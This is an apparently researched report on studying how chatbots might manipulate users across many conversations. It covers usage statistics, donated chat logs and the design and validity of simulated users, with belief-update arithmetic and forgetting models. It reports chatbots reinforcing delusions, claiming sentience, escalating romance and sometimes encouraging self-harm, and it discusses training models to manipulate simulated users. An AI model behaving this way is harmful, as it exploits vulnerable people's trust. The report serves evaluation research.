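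| Subject | Where and when | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Politics, public policy or social issues | Claude, September | 5.75% |
| Politics, broadly defined | Claude, Election Day | About 10% |
| Elections or voting | Claude, September | 0.51% |
| Elections or voting | Claude, Election Day | More than 5% |
| Whom or what to vote for | Claude, September | About 0.01% |
| Everyday money and work | Eight-week experiment | 4.5% |
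| Economic problems | Eight-week experiment | 1.8% |

People in the eight-week experiment had about 65 conversations each. At the September rates, someone who had that many conversations with Claude would touch on politics in about four of them, but three such people would together have only about one conversation about elections. Only about 25 of the 250,000 conversations included requests for advice on how to vote.

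The September figures support the argument that chatbots seldom discuss politics with users, but the Election Day figures weaken it, because the share of conversations about elections rose about tenfold just when people were deciding how to vote. Anthropic also found that users were much more likely to ask for help deciding in lower-profile contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures. Voters often know little about these, so a slanted answer might matter more. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, an outside analysis, likewise found that people mostly want information and want more of it near elections, although it too used data that Anthropic had published.

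Chatbots have more opportunities to influence some people on subjects other than elections. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's estimate that 2.9% of conversations with Claude involve emotional support, advice or companionship. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which 1.9% of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection. These are averages, and use varies widely between people. A fifth of the participants in the deactivation experiment had never used AI for social purposes, while other people may confide in a chatbot every night.

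Practical advice may offer the most opportunities for manipulation. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside research groups studied the company's logs. The Stanford group found that in over half of conversations, people gave Claude a task that would affect others or be hard to undo, most often when they wanted professional guidance on matters such as law or money. A chatbot that favoured one bank could try to steer users whenever they asked for financial advice, without waiting for an event such as an election.

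### Harm spread over many conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic researchers, searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones that could distort a user's view of reality or their moral judgements, or lead them to act against their own values. The most common severe problem, a risk of distorting the user's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. About one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable.

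Sharma and colleagues call this disempowerment *potential* because a transcript seldom shows what the user went on to believe or do. Some transcripts did show this, including those of people who sent messages Claude had written for them and later regretted it. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. Training models on such ratings could therefore unintentionally make the problem worse.

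A rate per conversation doesn't show how many people are at risk. Suppose 1,000 people have 65 conversations each, and one conversation in 1,000 is severe. The 65 severe conversations could come from 65 different people or all from one person. Multi-session manipulation would look more like the second case, but Sharma and colleagues couldn't tell the two apart because privacy rules limited them to one transcript at a time.

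Reviewers who read each transcript separately can also miss the harm entirely. Li and colleagues imagine someone who repeatedly asks an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic and plausible, and a reviewer would approve it. But over many sessions the assistant keeps confirming the same story, and the person finds it harder to consider other explanations.

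Outside researchers face tighter limits than Anthropic does. In the pilot, each group wrote questions, and Claude answered them for about 250,000 conversations. The groups saw only categories and the percentage of conversations in each, not the conversations themselves. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), every study drew a new random sample, so nobody could follow the same users over time. Anthropic also discards any category with too few users or conversations, and plans to raise these minimums substantially. This protects people's privacy, but a rare and severe form of manipulation would probably fall into a category small enough to be discarded.

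The wording of the questions also affects the results. If a question requires Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will name one even where nothing went wrong. Anthropic gave the Oxford group none of the answers to one question because it suspected that the wording had produced misleading categories. Outside researchers would find such mistakes hard to catch because they have no access to the conversations. The groups could practise on a public collection of chats, but these were more casual and creative than most conversations with Claude. Anthropic paid for the analysis and describes the pilot as slow and resource-intensive.

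Donated logs avoid many of these limits, because researchers can read one person's conversations in order. Moore and colleagues collected 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, that using chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Many came from a support group. A language model labelled each message using a list of 28 behaviours, and matched the researchers' majority view on 78% of the labels the researchers checked. It labelled 15.5% of users' messages as showing delusional thinking and 21.2% of chatbots' messages as presenting the chatbot as sentient.

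In the logs, chatbots also reinforced what users expressed. After someone expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages. Conversations went on more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side. Moore and colleagues note that such messages could be a cause or a result of excessive use. Panels have the same difficulty with loneliness. In response to 69 messages about suicide or self-harm, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help 56% of the time, and encouraged or assisted self-harm 10% of the time.

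Some participants wrote coded messages or performed rituals to bring back "their" chatbot in a new session and check that it was the same one. One user asked a chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality, then pasted the message into one conversation after another, refining it as they went. An experiment that compares chatbots with and without memory would not account for users who carry information between sessions themselves.

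These 19 cases can't show how common such spirals are. The researchers left out logs without evidence of delusions, so they also had no comparison group. Chatbots may have flattered thousands of other people just as much without doing them any lasting harm.

### What a model could do if it tried

Panels and logs record how existing products influence their users, not what the same models could do if someone instructed or trained them to manipulate. Even a panel of a million users could miss a model's ability to manipulate if the model never used it. A company could also change a chatbot's instructions the day after the last survey. And because a panel needs a released product, it can reveal harm only after people have been exposed, and slow effects only years later.

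Even so, some effects are unlikely to be found without panels or logs. No ethics committee would let researchers assign people prone to delusions to six months with a flattering chatbot, but some of these people already spend that long with one on their own. An experiment also measures only the outcomes its designers thought of, and few would have planned a test for ritual messages. Li and colleagues add that an average can hide a harmed group, although searching through many small groups produces false alarms. With a large panel that ran for years, researchers could look for such a group in half of the members and check the result in the other half.

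Records of past harm can also help developers test new models before release. *DelusionEval* (2026) turned transcripts from 18 people who reported delusional spirals into 677 conversation histories and gave them to newer chatbots, which still showed behaviours typical of such spirals. But the user's messages in each history are fixed, and were written in reply to an older chatbot. The test shows how a new model would continue the conversation, but not how the person would have answered or whether they would have come back the next day.

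## How is a simulated user built for a study of many sessions?

Panels and logs can reveal harm only after it has happened, and experiments on people have to stop short of serious harm. In a simulation, a language model plays the person, so researchers can test a manipulative model for simulated months without putting anyone at risk. A study of this kind runs as a loop:

1. The researcher draws a persona and a set of starting beliefs.
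2. The simulated user has a conversation with the model under test.
3. The researcher questions the simulated user privately.
4. A program updates the simulated user's memory and state.
5. Simulated time passes, in which the user forgets some things and hears others from elsewhere.
6. The program decides whether the user comes back.
7. If the user does, the loop starts again from step 2.

Most published simulations of influence cover only one conversation, so their designers don't have to specify what happens in steps 5 and 6. *MERIT* (Kirti, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) observes that research on persuasive dialogue in general is also mostly limited to single conversations.

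### Drawing a person and questioning them

The quickest way to make personas is to combine traits. Kirti and colleagues simulated customers of a car insurer by combining seven customer types, such as sceptical or budget-conscious, with five personality traits and three income levels. Three experts then cut the 105 combinations to 60 that seemed plausible and distinct. These personas are varied, but their proportions don't match those among real customers, so an average over the 60 would not estimate the effect on the public.

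Other researchers start from records of real people. In *SimAI*, Li, Narang and colleagues (2026) derived 3,096 patient profiles from 516 psychotherapy case reports. The model under test shouldn't see the simulated user's profile. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) describes a simulation, *PersuArena*, in which the persuader has to work out from the conversation how trusting the user is and what kind of argument they resist.

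A simulated user's starting beliefs may matter more than its personality. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) paired each human participant with a language model that was given the person's demographic and personality data. The models could not predict people's later opinions at all unless they were also given the initial ones. Researchers would therefore benefit from taking starting beliefs from a survey that asked real people the same question.

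Private questioning is necessary because a simulated user's conversation may not reveal its change of opinion. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) reports 4,400 simulations in which language models read and posted messages on a small social network. After each of ten rounds, the researchers put a seven-point question to every model being persuaded and recorded the probability of each answer. If *p*ₖ is the probability of answer *k*, the belief score is

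*b* = Σ *p*ₖ(*k* − 1)/6,

which runs from 0 to 1. The models rarely mentioned in their posts the shifts that this score detected.

Repeated questions can change a human participant's answers. Researchers can avoid this with a simulated user by questioning a copy and then deleting it, which keeps the survey out of the original's memory.

### A plain prompt or an explicit state

The simplest simulated user is a language model given a description of a person and told to reply as that person would. *Embedded AI Companion System on Edge Devices* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.5 this way to play the user of an AI companion. Each session represented a sitting of one to three hours, after which the user left until the next day. The prompts for later sessions included summaries of earlier ones.

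This method is easy to set up, but the simulated user's opinion is stored only as text in a prompt. If a summary leaves out that the user was starting to doubt a policy, the doubt is gone by the next session. The researcher also cannot make the user forget exactly half of a shift in opinion, because the shift is not recorded as a number.

An explicit state is a record that a program keeps outside the language model. In *Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave each simulated child or young adult such a state, made up of psychological variables between 0 and 1, such as separation anxiety. After each simulated day, a language model read the conversation and proposed changes to the variables, and the program limited each change to 0.2. Another language model turned the numbers into an inner monologue of concrete fears and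 wishes. The model playing the user received this monologue and some memories, but not the numbers.

The limit prevents drastic change overnight, but a variable can still go from 0 to 1 in five days, so the limit does little to keep change realistic over a month. The size of each change is also still a language model's guess.

The user in *SimAI* has a different kind of state, a network of linked thoughts, emotions, behaviours and bodily sensations. For example, anxiety might lead someone to avoid talking about their problems, which isolates them and makes the anxiety worse. Some links start hidden, and a remark in the conversation can activate them. This would suit a test of manipulation, because the model under test would have to find the user's weak points.

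### A user with linked beliefs

The simulated user in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) relies more on arithmetic. It has a Bayesian network, which is a set of linked statements, each with a probability that depends on the statements that influence it. One statement is the proposition under debate, such as "social media are making people stupid". The others are beliefs that bear on it, for example that short videos reduce people's attention span.

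The researchers built a network for each of 27 propositions before any conversation took place. One language model suggested four related beliefs and drew the links. A second estimated how likely a randomly chosen American adult would be to give each of the 32 possible combinations of true and false answers to the proposition and the four beliefs. The researchers calculated the network's probabilities from these estimates and removed links with no clear effect, which left an average of 3.45 beliefs per network.

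Each simulated user starts with a level of belief in the proposition, drawn from one of five bands ranging from very low to very high. It also has one of three temperaments, which makes it responsive to logic, emotion or authority.

When the persuader sends a message, a language model splits it into at most five claims. It scores how relevant each claim is to each belief, how far the claim supports the persuader's side, and how much it relies on logic, emotion or authority. A program then calculates the force of a claim on a belief:

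*f* = (*φ*/3) × *r*.

Here *r* is the claim's relevance to the belief, from 0 to 1, and *φ* is its strength, which is greater if its style suits the user's temperament. If *p* is the support score, also from 0 to 1, the direction of the push is

*u* = 2(*p* − 0.5).

When *u* is positive, the program multiplies the odds of the belief by 1 + *f* × *u*. When *u* is negative, it divides them by 1 + *f* × |*u*|.

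Suppose, with invented numbers, that the user gives a probability of 0.40 to the belief about attention spans. The proposition has a probability of 0.7 if that belief is true and 0.2 if it is false, so its overall probability is also 0.40. The persuader cites a study on short videos, with a force of 0.2 and a support score of 0.9. Then *u* is 0.8, and the program multiplies the odds of the belief by 1.16. The belief rises from 0.40 to 0.44, and the proposition follows it from 0.40 to

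0.44 × 0.7 + 0.56 × 0.2 = 0.42.

When a claim links one belief to another, such as "if attention spans shrink, people learn less", the program changes only the cases where the first part is true.

In the last step, a language model receives the new probabilities, the conversation so far and the list of claims, and writes the simulated user's reply. The reply is therefore based on a change in belief that is already recorded. If a model is simply prompted to play a user, researchers have to infer any belief from what it writes.

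Moore and colleagues also tried describing the network in a prompt and letting a language model decide for itself how its views changed. A language-model judge rated this version's behaviour as less human than that of the version that calculated these changes arithmetically.

Their conversations lasted four turns, and the rules don't suit twenty sessions because changes in the simulated user never fade and the equations don't discount an argument the user has already heard. If the program gave the same claim about short videos the same high score once in each of twenty sessions, the belief in the example would rise from 0.40 to 0.93, whereas a real person would probably have stopped listening.

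### What happens between sessions

A multi-session version would need to model trust, which Moore and colleagues leave out. One possible model is the simulated user in *CompanionBench* (Liu, Chai and colleagues, 2026), which has private matters at three depths and reveals a deeper one only after the chatbot has shown real understanding. If the chatbot judges, lectures or rushes the user, the user withdraws quickly and opens up again slowly. A designer could store a trust score that changes in this way, carry it from one conversation to the next, and multiply the force of each claim by it.

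There is little evidence for setting such a score. Liu and colleagues trained their simulator on hundreds of thousands of messages from real users, but only 2.28% showed someone disclosing something deep to a chatbot that had earned their trust, so they had to generate more examples artificially. The simulator therefore learned deep disclosure, the behaviour a patient manipulator would most want to produce, largely from invented conversations.

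The simulated user also has to forget. In the following invented example, a user's belief in a proposition starts at 0.30, and each session adds 0.3 to its log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. The starting log-odds are ln(0.30/0.70) = −0.85. Without forgetting, four sessions add 1.2, giving 0.35, which corresponds to a belief of 0.59. If half of the accumulated shift fades before each new session, the shift grows like this:

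0.3 → 0.45 → 0.525 → 0.5625.

The log-odds end at −0.28 and the belief at 0.43. The user now finishes on the other side of the question.

| Share of the shift that survives to the next session | Belief after 4 sessions | Belief after 20 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| 80% | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| 50% | 0.43 | 0.44 |

The model under test is equally persuasive in all three rows, but the forgetting rate that the designer chose determines whether it looks harmless or able to convince almost anyone. The result also depends on when the researcher asks the final question. In the last row, waiting after the fourth session until half of the shift had faded again would give a belief of 0.36 instead of 0.43.

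The middle row uses the weekly rate implied by one-month follow-ups in studies of political persuasion, but those studies suggest that forgetting slows over time. Until someone measures how people forget between repeated conversations, researchers should report simulation results for a range of rates.

Between sessions, people also hear from friends, read the news and have things happen to them. Kirti and colleagues' simulated customers can have an accident or a change of income before a session, which alters how they negotiate. *E2Sim* (Gong, Yin and colleagues, 2026) simulates 60 days of everyday life. It introduces outside events and schedules delayed consequences, and a simulated person reacts to an event only after learning of it. A study of manipulation could use the same method to have a friend contradict the chatbot, or to have the user discover that something the chatbot said was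 false.

Gong and colleagues also found that language models tended to choose actions that turned out well, even when told to consider setbacks. The researchers reduced this bias by generating several possible outcomes, from good to bad, and picking one at random. Without such a correction, simulated users might rarely experience the bereavements and job losses that a manipulator could exploit.

Finally, the simulated user needs to be able to stop coming back. Otherwise, a model can push hard without losing the user, and the simulation will tend to favour crude persistence. The chance of returning could depend on how useful the last conversation was, how much the user trusts the chatbot and whether the user has noticed its agenda. Return rates from product panels would be a better guide to that chance than those from paid experiments.

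The model under test also needs a memory to plan across sessions. Kirti and colleagues built one for their sales agent. It records past conversations, the concessions each customer made, signs of the customer's changing attitude, and which strategies worked. A separate library stores explanations of why those strategies worked. Without such aids, the model would meet the user as a stranger in every session, and the test would show only what it can do in a first meeting.

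### Simulations that go beyond one conversation

Several recent simulations of chatbot use stay within a single conversation. *CompanionBench* runs for 20 turns, and *CoMPASS* (2026), which tests whether models encourage users to treat them as friends or partners, stops after at most 12. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) approximates earlier contact by having each simulated user exchange some personal history with the app before the test, because companion apps often behave differently with a new user. This gives the app a history to use, but it doesn't show how the user would have changed while that history built up.

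The simulations in the table cover longer periods.

| Simulation | Contact | What changes the user | What the researchers assess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | 30 simulated days, up to 7 turns a day | Conversations and daily events | Safety of the chatbot's replies |
| Kirti and colleagues | At least one conversation a year for over ten years | Life events and earlier dealings | Quality of the sales agent's replies |
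| Myakala, Agrawal and Manche (2026), in *BeliefShift* | 10 to 50 sessions, at least a day apart | A schedule fixed in advance | Whether a model keeps track of the user's beliefs |
| Gong and colleagues | 60 simulated days, with no chatbot trying to influence anyone | Actions, outside events and delayed consequences | Whether the simulated lives stay coherent |

The simulated users in *BeliefShift* change their minds about health and politics over many sessions, but they do so on a schedule, whatever the model under test says. It therefore doesn't test gradual steering. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026), another simulation spanning weeks to months, tests how well an assistant remembers changing preferences, so it doesn't test steering either.

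Shen and colleagues came closest to studying relationship-building. They ran 432 trials in which six models acted as companions for simulated users aged 3 to 29, and had a language model score each day's replies for safety from 0 to 4. They report that short tests overestimate safety, because in many trials the average score fell below its first-day level. By day 30, between 37.5% and 55.6% of trials were still at or above that level, depending on the model.

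This measure can't support the conclusion by itself. Every trial is at its first-day level on day 1, so the share starts at 100% and can only fall. If the scores just fluctuated around a steady average, about half of the trials would start above that average and later drop below their first-day score. At day 30, the share averaged 47% across the six models. Comparing the average scores on day 1 and day 30 would be a fairer test of whether the replies became less safe.

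The published results also include no outcome for the user. The psychological variables affect what the simulated user says next, but the scores measure the chatbot's behaviour. Every simulated user returns for all 30 days, so there is no data on dropout either.

Kirti and colleagues come closest to a study of persuasion, since they record each year whether the agent won the customer over. Their memory system scored 4.10 and 4.74 out of 5 for persuasive appeal with two underlying models, higher than other memory systems. These scores don't show that ten years of acquaintance made anyone easier to persuade. To show that, they would have to compare each customer with an identical one meeting the agent for the first time.

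None of these studies was designed to measure the repetition effect. The parts for such a study exist, but in separate papers. Moore and colleagues include belief updates, Liu and colleagues include trust, and Gong and colleagues include the passage of time.

### What it costs and what it allows

Suppose researchers want 1,000 simulated users to have 20 sessions each, with 20 calls to a language model per session and 3,000 tokens per call. A token is a piece of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. The total is

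1,000 × 20 × 20 × 3,000 = 1.2 billion tokens.

Prices vary widely between models, and text that a model writes usually costs more than text it reads. At an average of $1 per million tokens, the simulated study would cost $1,200, and at $10 it would cost $12,000. Paying 1,000 people the $56 that participants could earn in the five-day and eight-week trials would cost $56,000. The simulation would cost that much only if tokens averaged about $47 per million.

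Each exchange with a simulated user like Moore and colleagues' takes three calls: one for the model under test, one to split its message into claims, and one to write the user's answer. Twenty calls therefore allow only six exchanges, with two calls left for private questions and memory.

Most of the tokens are text that the model rereads. The sessions in *BeliefShift* contain about 2,000 tokens each, but the estimate above allows 60,000 per session because every call has to include instructions and earlier text. If each call also included the full transcripts of all previous sessions, at 2,000 tokens each, the study would need another 7.6 billion tokens. Summaries use far fewer tokens, but the simulated user forgets whatever they leave out, without anyone having decided what it should forget.

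Time is a smaller problem. At ten seconds per call, one user's 400 calls would take a little over an hour, and many users can run at once, so months of simulated contact can be run in an afternoon. Researchers can save money by sending requests in batches and waiting longer for the replies. *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes generating 22,000 sessions as too slow and expensive in real time, but acceptable through a batch service. Batching works less well when each message depends on the previous reply. If every batch took an hour, 400 calls in a row would take more than two weeks.

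Simulated users cost little, so researchers can practically compare many models, whereas a human experiment needs a separate group of participants for each extra model. Liu and colleagues tested 28 models in both Chinese and English.

Simulation also lets researchers test goals that would be too harmful to test on people. For example, a model can spend six simulated months trying to get a simulated widower to give up his savings. Researchers could also train the model against such users to bring out its full ability to manipulate. Moore and colleagues warn that the same tools could help someone build a more effective manipulator.

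Perhaps the greatest advantage of a simulated user is that researchers can copy it. To measure the repetition effect, they could put the same user in all four groups, which combine a steered or neutral model with one conversation or many. They could also save a user's state after the tenth session and run the eleventh in several ways to find out which remark made the difference. Because language models choose their words partly at random, even an exact copy won't repeat a conversation word for word, so each version needs several runs.

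Simulated users played by the same language model share its tendencies, so even 1,000 of them are not strong evidence on their own. Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, found that simulated users tend to be more talkative, more forthcoming and easier to please than real ones. Adding more users is inexpensive and makes an estimate more precise, but it doesn't correct the errors these differences cause.

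## Do simulated users respond to influence as people do?

Simulated users often respond to influence differently from people. Some change their minds when nobody has given them a reason to, while others resist persuasion that works on people. Nearly all comparisons with real people cover a single conversation or less, so researchers know least about the accuracy of long simulations, which are the ones they would most like to use in place of people.

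### Restating a claim instead of arguing for it

Moore and colleagues checked whether their simulated user with linked beliefs responded more to arguments than to bare assertions. In some conversations, OpenAI's GPT-5 argued for or against a proposition. In others, a program repeated one sentence every turn, stating only that the proposition was true or false. The researchers also tested two simpler simulated users: a language model with a plain prompt, and one whose prompt described the belief network.

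On a scale from 0 to 1, the plain model's belief moved 0.076 further when the program restated the claim than when GPT-5 argued for it. The Bayesian user's belief moved 0.069 less after the restatements than after GPT-5's arguments. In one case, on whether governments should have the right to censor the internet, the plain model's score hardly changed after GPT-5's arguments but rose from 0.03 to 0.92 after the restatements.

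| Test | Plain prompt | Prompt describing the network | Bayesian user | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra movement from restating a claim | +0.076 | +0.098 | −0.069 | Not tested |
| Rank of restatement among six persuaders | 2nd | 1st | 6th | Not tested |
| Gap between arguing for and against a claim | 0.154 | 0.236 | 0.077 | Not tested |
| Error in predicting a real person's beliefs | 0.1454 | 0.1450 | 0.1429 | 0.1507 |
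| Human-likeness, scored by a language model | 64.7 | 64.2 | 81.3 | 80.0 |

The second row shows how much the choice of simulator matters. The six persuaders were five leading language models and the restating program, which is a one-line script. The script appeared more persuasive than four of the five models with the plain simulator, but came last with the Bayesian user.

The Bayesian user's result is probably more realistic, but it follows partly from the design, because this user responds to logic, emotion and authority, and a bare restatement contains little of these. Moore and colleagues did not run a matching test on people, who may also change their answers a little when they hear something repeated. Such a test would be cheap, since about 170 people in each of two groups would be enough to detect a difference of 7.6 points if people's answers have a standard deviation of 25 points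 out of 100.

The third row measures whether a simulated user is easier to push one way than the other. For example, the model whose prompt described the network went from 0.01 to 0.93 when GPT-5 argued that felons should regain the right to vote. When it started at 0.99 and GPT-5 argued the opposite, its score did not change. In a study of political steering, this asymmetry would look like a difference in how well the persuader argues each side.

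The last two rows are weaker evidence. For the prediction test, the researchers compared each simulator's answers with those of people who had started with similar beliefs about one proposition. They also used one person's answers to predict another's, and the last column gives that result. All three simulators did slightly better than a real person, but this doesn't show that they are more human. When one person's answers predict another's, the quirks of both add to the error, whereas a simulator that always gave the average answer would add no quirks of its own. The simulators also scored almost the same as each other, and Moore and colleagues treat the result as a pilot signal.

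A language model assigned the human-likeness scores after reading the transcripts and belief reports. It rated the Bayesian user as human-like as real people, but such a judge can only measure how closely a conversation matches a language model's representation of how people behave.

### How people change their minds

Moore and colleagues ran four-turn conversations with real people. About half of the participants barely moved, while the rest moved a lot early on and then partway back.

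*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* compared 391 British adults with language models that simulated each of them individually. The participants read three Reddit comments on each of three subjects, including universal basic income. They often kept their original view, but when they changed it, they tended to change it a lot. The simulated views changed more often and by less.

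An average can hide this difference. When the models knew each person's initial view, five of the six showed no significant bias in either direction. Yet the six models were wrong about individuals by an average of 0.64 to 0.90 points on a five-point scale, where one point separates "agree" from "strongly agree". This error is especially serious for a study of gradual steering, because a simulated user that shifts its view a little every time will look easy to move by small steps, even if most real people would not shift at even the first step.

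The models also could not predict which comments a person would find most convincing. The average correlation between their rankings and the person's was between −0.04 and 0.02. If a manipulative model learned by trial and error which arguments worked on such simulated users, it might learn little about people.

Even the wording of the question affected some models' responses. People's support for a basic income fell by about 0.4 points whether the statement they rated was for or against it. When Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the same people, support fell by 0.54 points with one wording and 0.05 with the other. A researcher who questions simulated users after every session could therefore create or hide an effect by the way they word the question.

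Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, used real changes of view from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, where people post an opinion and mark the replies that changed it. The researchers collected 3,016 pairs of replies to the same post, in which only one reply had changed the poster's mind. Eight language models played the poster and judged each reply separately.

The models got 41% to 46% of the replies wrong, compared with about 50% for a coin toss. Their scores on Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.079 to 0.178.

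Half of the replies had changed someone's mind. GLM-4.7 accepted only about 38% of these, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted 84%. Of the replies that had failed, GLM-4.7 accepted about 27% and Gemini about 75%. The same persuader would therefore look weak when tested on GLM-4.7 and strong when tested on Gemini. The models also agreed with each other more than with people, so getting the same result from several simulators adds little independent confirmation.

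Some of the disagreement is unavoidable, because people are hard to predict. Posters may also have failed to mark replies that influenced them, and the study doesn't report how well another person would have done. But the posters' unpredictability can't explain why two models gave such different answers about the same replies.

Chen and colleagues also found that the models gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility. Appeals to fear or guilt might therefore look less effective in a simulation than they are with real people. The models favoured replies that stayed close to the original post, while replies that introduced new material were more likely to persuade people.

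Tests on simulated users may overstate how well pressure to conform works. In *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026) had 12 open models stand in for 341 people who had rated political statements, seen other people's ratings and been free to change their own. Among the people, the correlation between how far their ratings were from the others' and how much they then changed them was about 0.32. The correlation was higher for 11 of the 12 models, significantly so for eight. The remaining model, a small one, showed almost no tendency to conform. A chatbot that tells users "most people agree with this" would probably sway most of these simulated users more than the people they represent.

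### A simulated user that only reasons

A simulator can also make a persuader look less capable than it is. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, in a game where the persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. The persuader has all the information about the proposals, and the target has only some of it. To win, the persuader has to reveal certain facts and withhold others.

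The first target was a program that always chose the proposal best suited to its assigned values, given the information it had. It answered questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, and rhetoric had no effect on it. In some games the persuader could see the target's values and information, while in others it had to ask about them. The researchers then replaced the program with people, who first acted on assigned values and later on their own.

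| Target | o3, target's values and knowledge hidden | o3, shown | Human persuader, hidden | Human persuader, shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational program | 6% | 65% | 29% | 22% |
| People with assigned values | 51% | 66% | 34% | 35% |
| People with their own values | 43% | 94% | 37% | 54% |

Revealing facts at random would succeed at most about 10% of the time. When the target's values and knowledge were hidden, o3 persuaded people about half the time. A tester who had only the program would have concluded that o3 could not persuade such a target.

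The researchers checked whether o3 had played better against people. Using transcripts of its games with people who had assigned values, they worked out what the program would have chosen given the same facts. When the target's values and knowledge were hidden from o3, it persuaded people in 51% of those games but would have persuaded the program in 2%. Much of the difference therefore came from how people respond. When two proposals seemed equally good, the program kept its first choice, while people could go along with the persuader. People could also volunteer what they wanted, so o3 rarely had to ask.

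The people's choices always served their assigned values at least as well as the program's would have, and in 19% of games they served them better. A simulated user can therefore be too hard to persuade without being better than people at protecting its own interests.

The percentages for human targets are uncertain because each comes from between 18 and 62 games. The researchers also discarded more than half of the games with people, mostly because the targets' first choices didn't fit their values. But these problems are unlikely to explain the whole gap between 6% and 51%.

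### Customers who never complain

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 customer-service tasks, such as changing a flight or returning a purchase. Both the simulators and the people played assigned roles and dealt with the same AI agent. The best simulator scored 76 out of 100 on an index of similarity to real users. Separate groups of people scored about 93 when compared with one another.

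The simulated customers were more cooperative and more alike than the real ones. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite and only 1% were short, compared with 15% and 29% of people's messages. When something went wrong, simulated customers tended to suggest another approach, while people were more likely to blame the agent. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators.

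These tasks did not involve manipulation, but much of what the simulators lacked is behaviour people use to resist it. Someone who hears that an offer ends tonight may ask why, complain or stop replying. A simulated user that stays polite and supplies whatever the model asks for would make crude pressure look more effective than it is. It could also hide manipulation, because a model that turns to threats or guilt only after a refusal will rarely do so with a user that seldom refuses.

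Simulated users may also return too readily in a study of many sessions. When GPT-5.1 and the human customers rated the same conversations, GPT-5.1 rated the customers' willingness to use the agent again 0.83 points higher than the customers did, on a scale with at most five options. A simulation that used such ratings to decide who returns would lose too few users.

With four simulators that other researchers had trained to imitate people, the agent instead succeeded less often than it did with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to poor role-playing rather than realistic behaviour. More capable models were not reliably better simulators. When the researchers told GPT-5 mini about the differences they had found, some of its habits became more human, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

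Training a model on records of people in the same setting can help it simulate them. In *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2025) had models predict the next action of real Amazon shoppers. The best model that relied on prompting was right 11.9% of the time, while a much smaller model trained on shoppers' actions was right 17.3% of the time. Web pages offer many things to click, so high accuracy was unlikely, and the models are now old. Training a simulated target of manipulation this way would require records of manipulation, which are much harder to collect than shopping records.

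### Correcting simulated results with a human sample

Researchers don't need a perfect simulator if they can measure its errors. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, review methods of statistical calibration, which combine a large simulated sample with a smaller human one. In the simplest version,

estimate = simulated mean over many cases + average of (human − simulated) over matched cases.

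In a matched case, a real person and a simulated version of that person go through the same experiment. Suppose 10,000 simulated users move by an average of 8 points. Another 200 real people move by 3 points, and their simulated counterparts move by 7.5. The estimate is

8 + (3 − 7.5) = 3.5 points.

The human sample alone would have given an estimate of 3. The correction removes the simulator's exaggeration. The large simulated sample also shows that the simulated counterparts of these 200 people moved slightly less than the average simulated user, so the 200 people were probably slightly harder to move than average too.

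This simple version can be less precise than ignoring the simulation, because a bad simulator adds random error of its own. A better version gives the simulated answers a weight *λ*:

estimate = *λ* × simulated mean + average of (human − *λ* × simulated).

The estimate is the human average when *λ* = 0 and the simple version when *λ* = 1. If *r* is the correlation between simulated and human answers, the best *λ* with a very large simulated sample is *r* times the ratio of the human standard deviation to the simulated one. The number of people needed then shrinks by the fraction *r*², so a correlation of 0.5 reduces the human sample by at most a quarter.

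The table shows how many people a study with simulated users would need to match the precision of a study with 1,000 people and no simulation. It assumes unlimited simulated users, whose answers vary as much as people's do.

| Correlation (*r*) | People needed, simple version | People needed, best weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1,400 | 910 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 750 |
| 0.7 | 600 | 510 |
| 0.9 | 200 | 190 |

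Savings have been large where the answers are easy to predict. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) covers models that rate text, which relies on the same statistics. With an *r*² of 0.7 and 2,000 model ratings, 65 human reviews can replace 200. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) advises against using a model as a judge if *r*² is below 0.2 (a correlation below about 0.45).

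Human opinions and choices are harder to predict. In one study that Hullman and colleagues describe, adding 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human decisions was at most as informative as having 11,275 human decisions. This implies a correlation of roughly 0.35 between the simulated and human decisions. In two large surveys, simulated answers increased the effective sample size by up to 14%.

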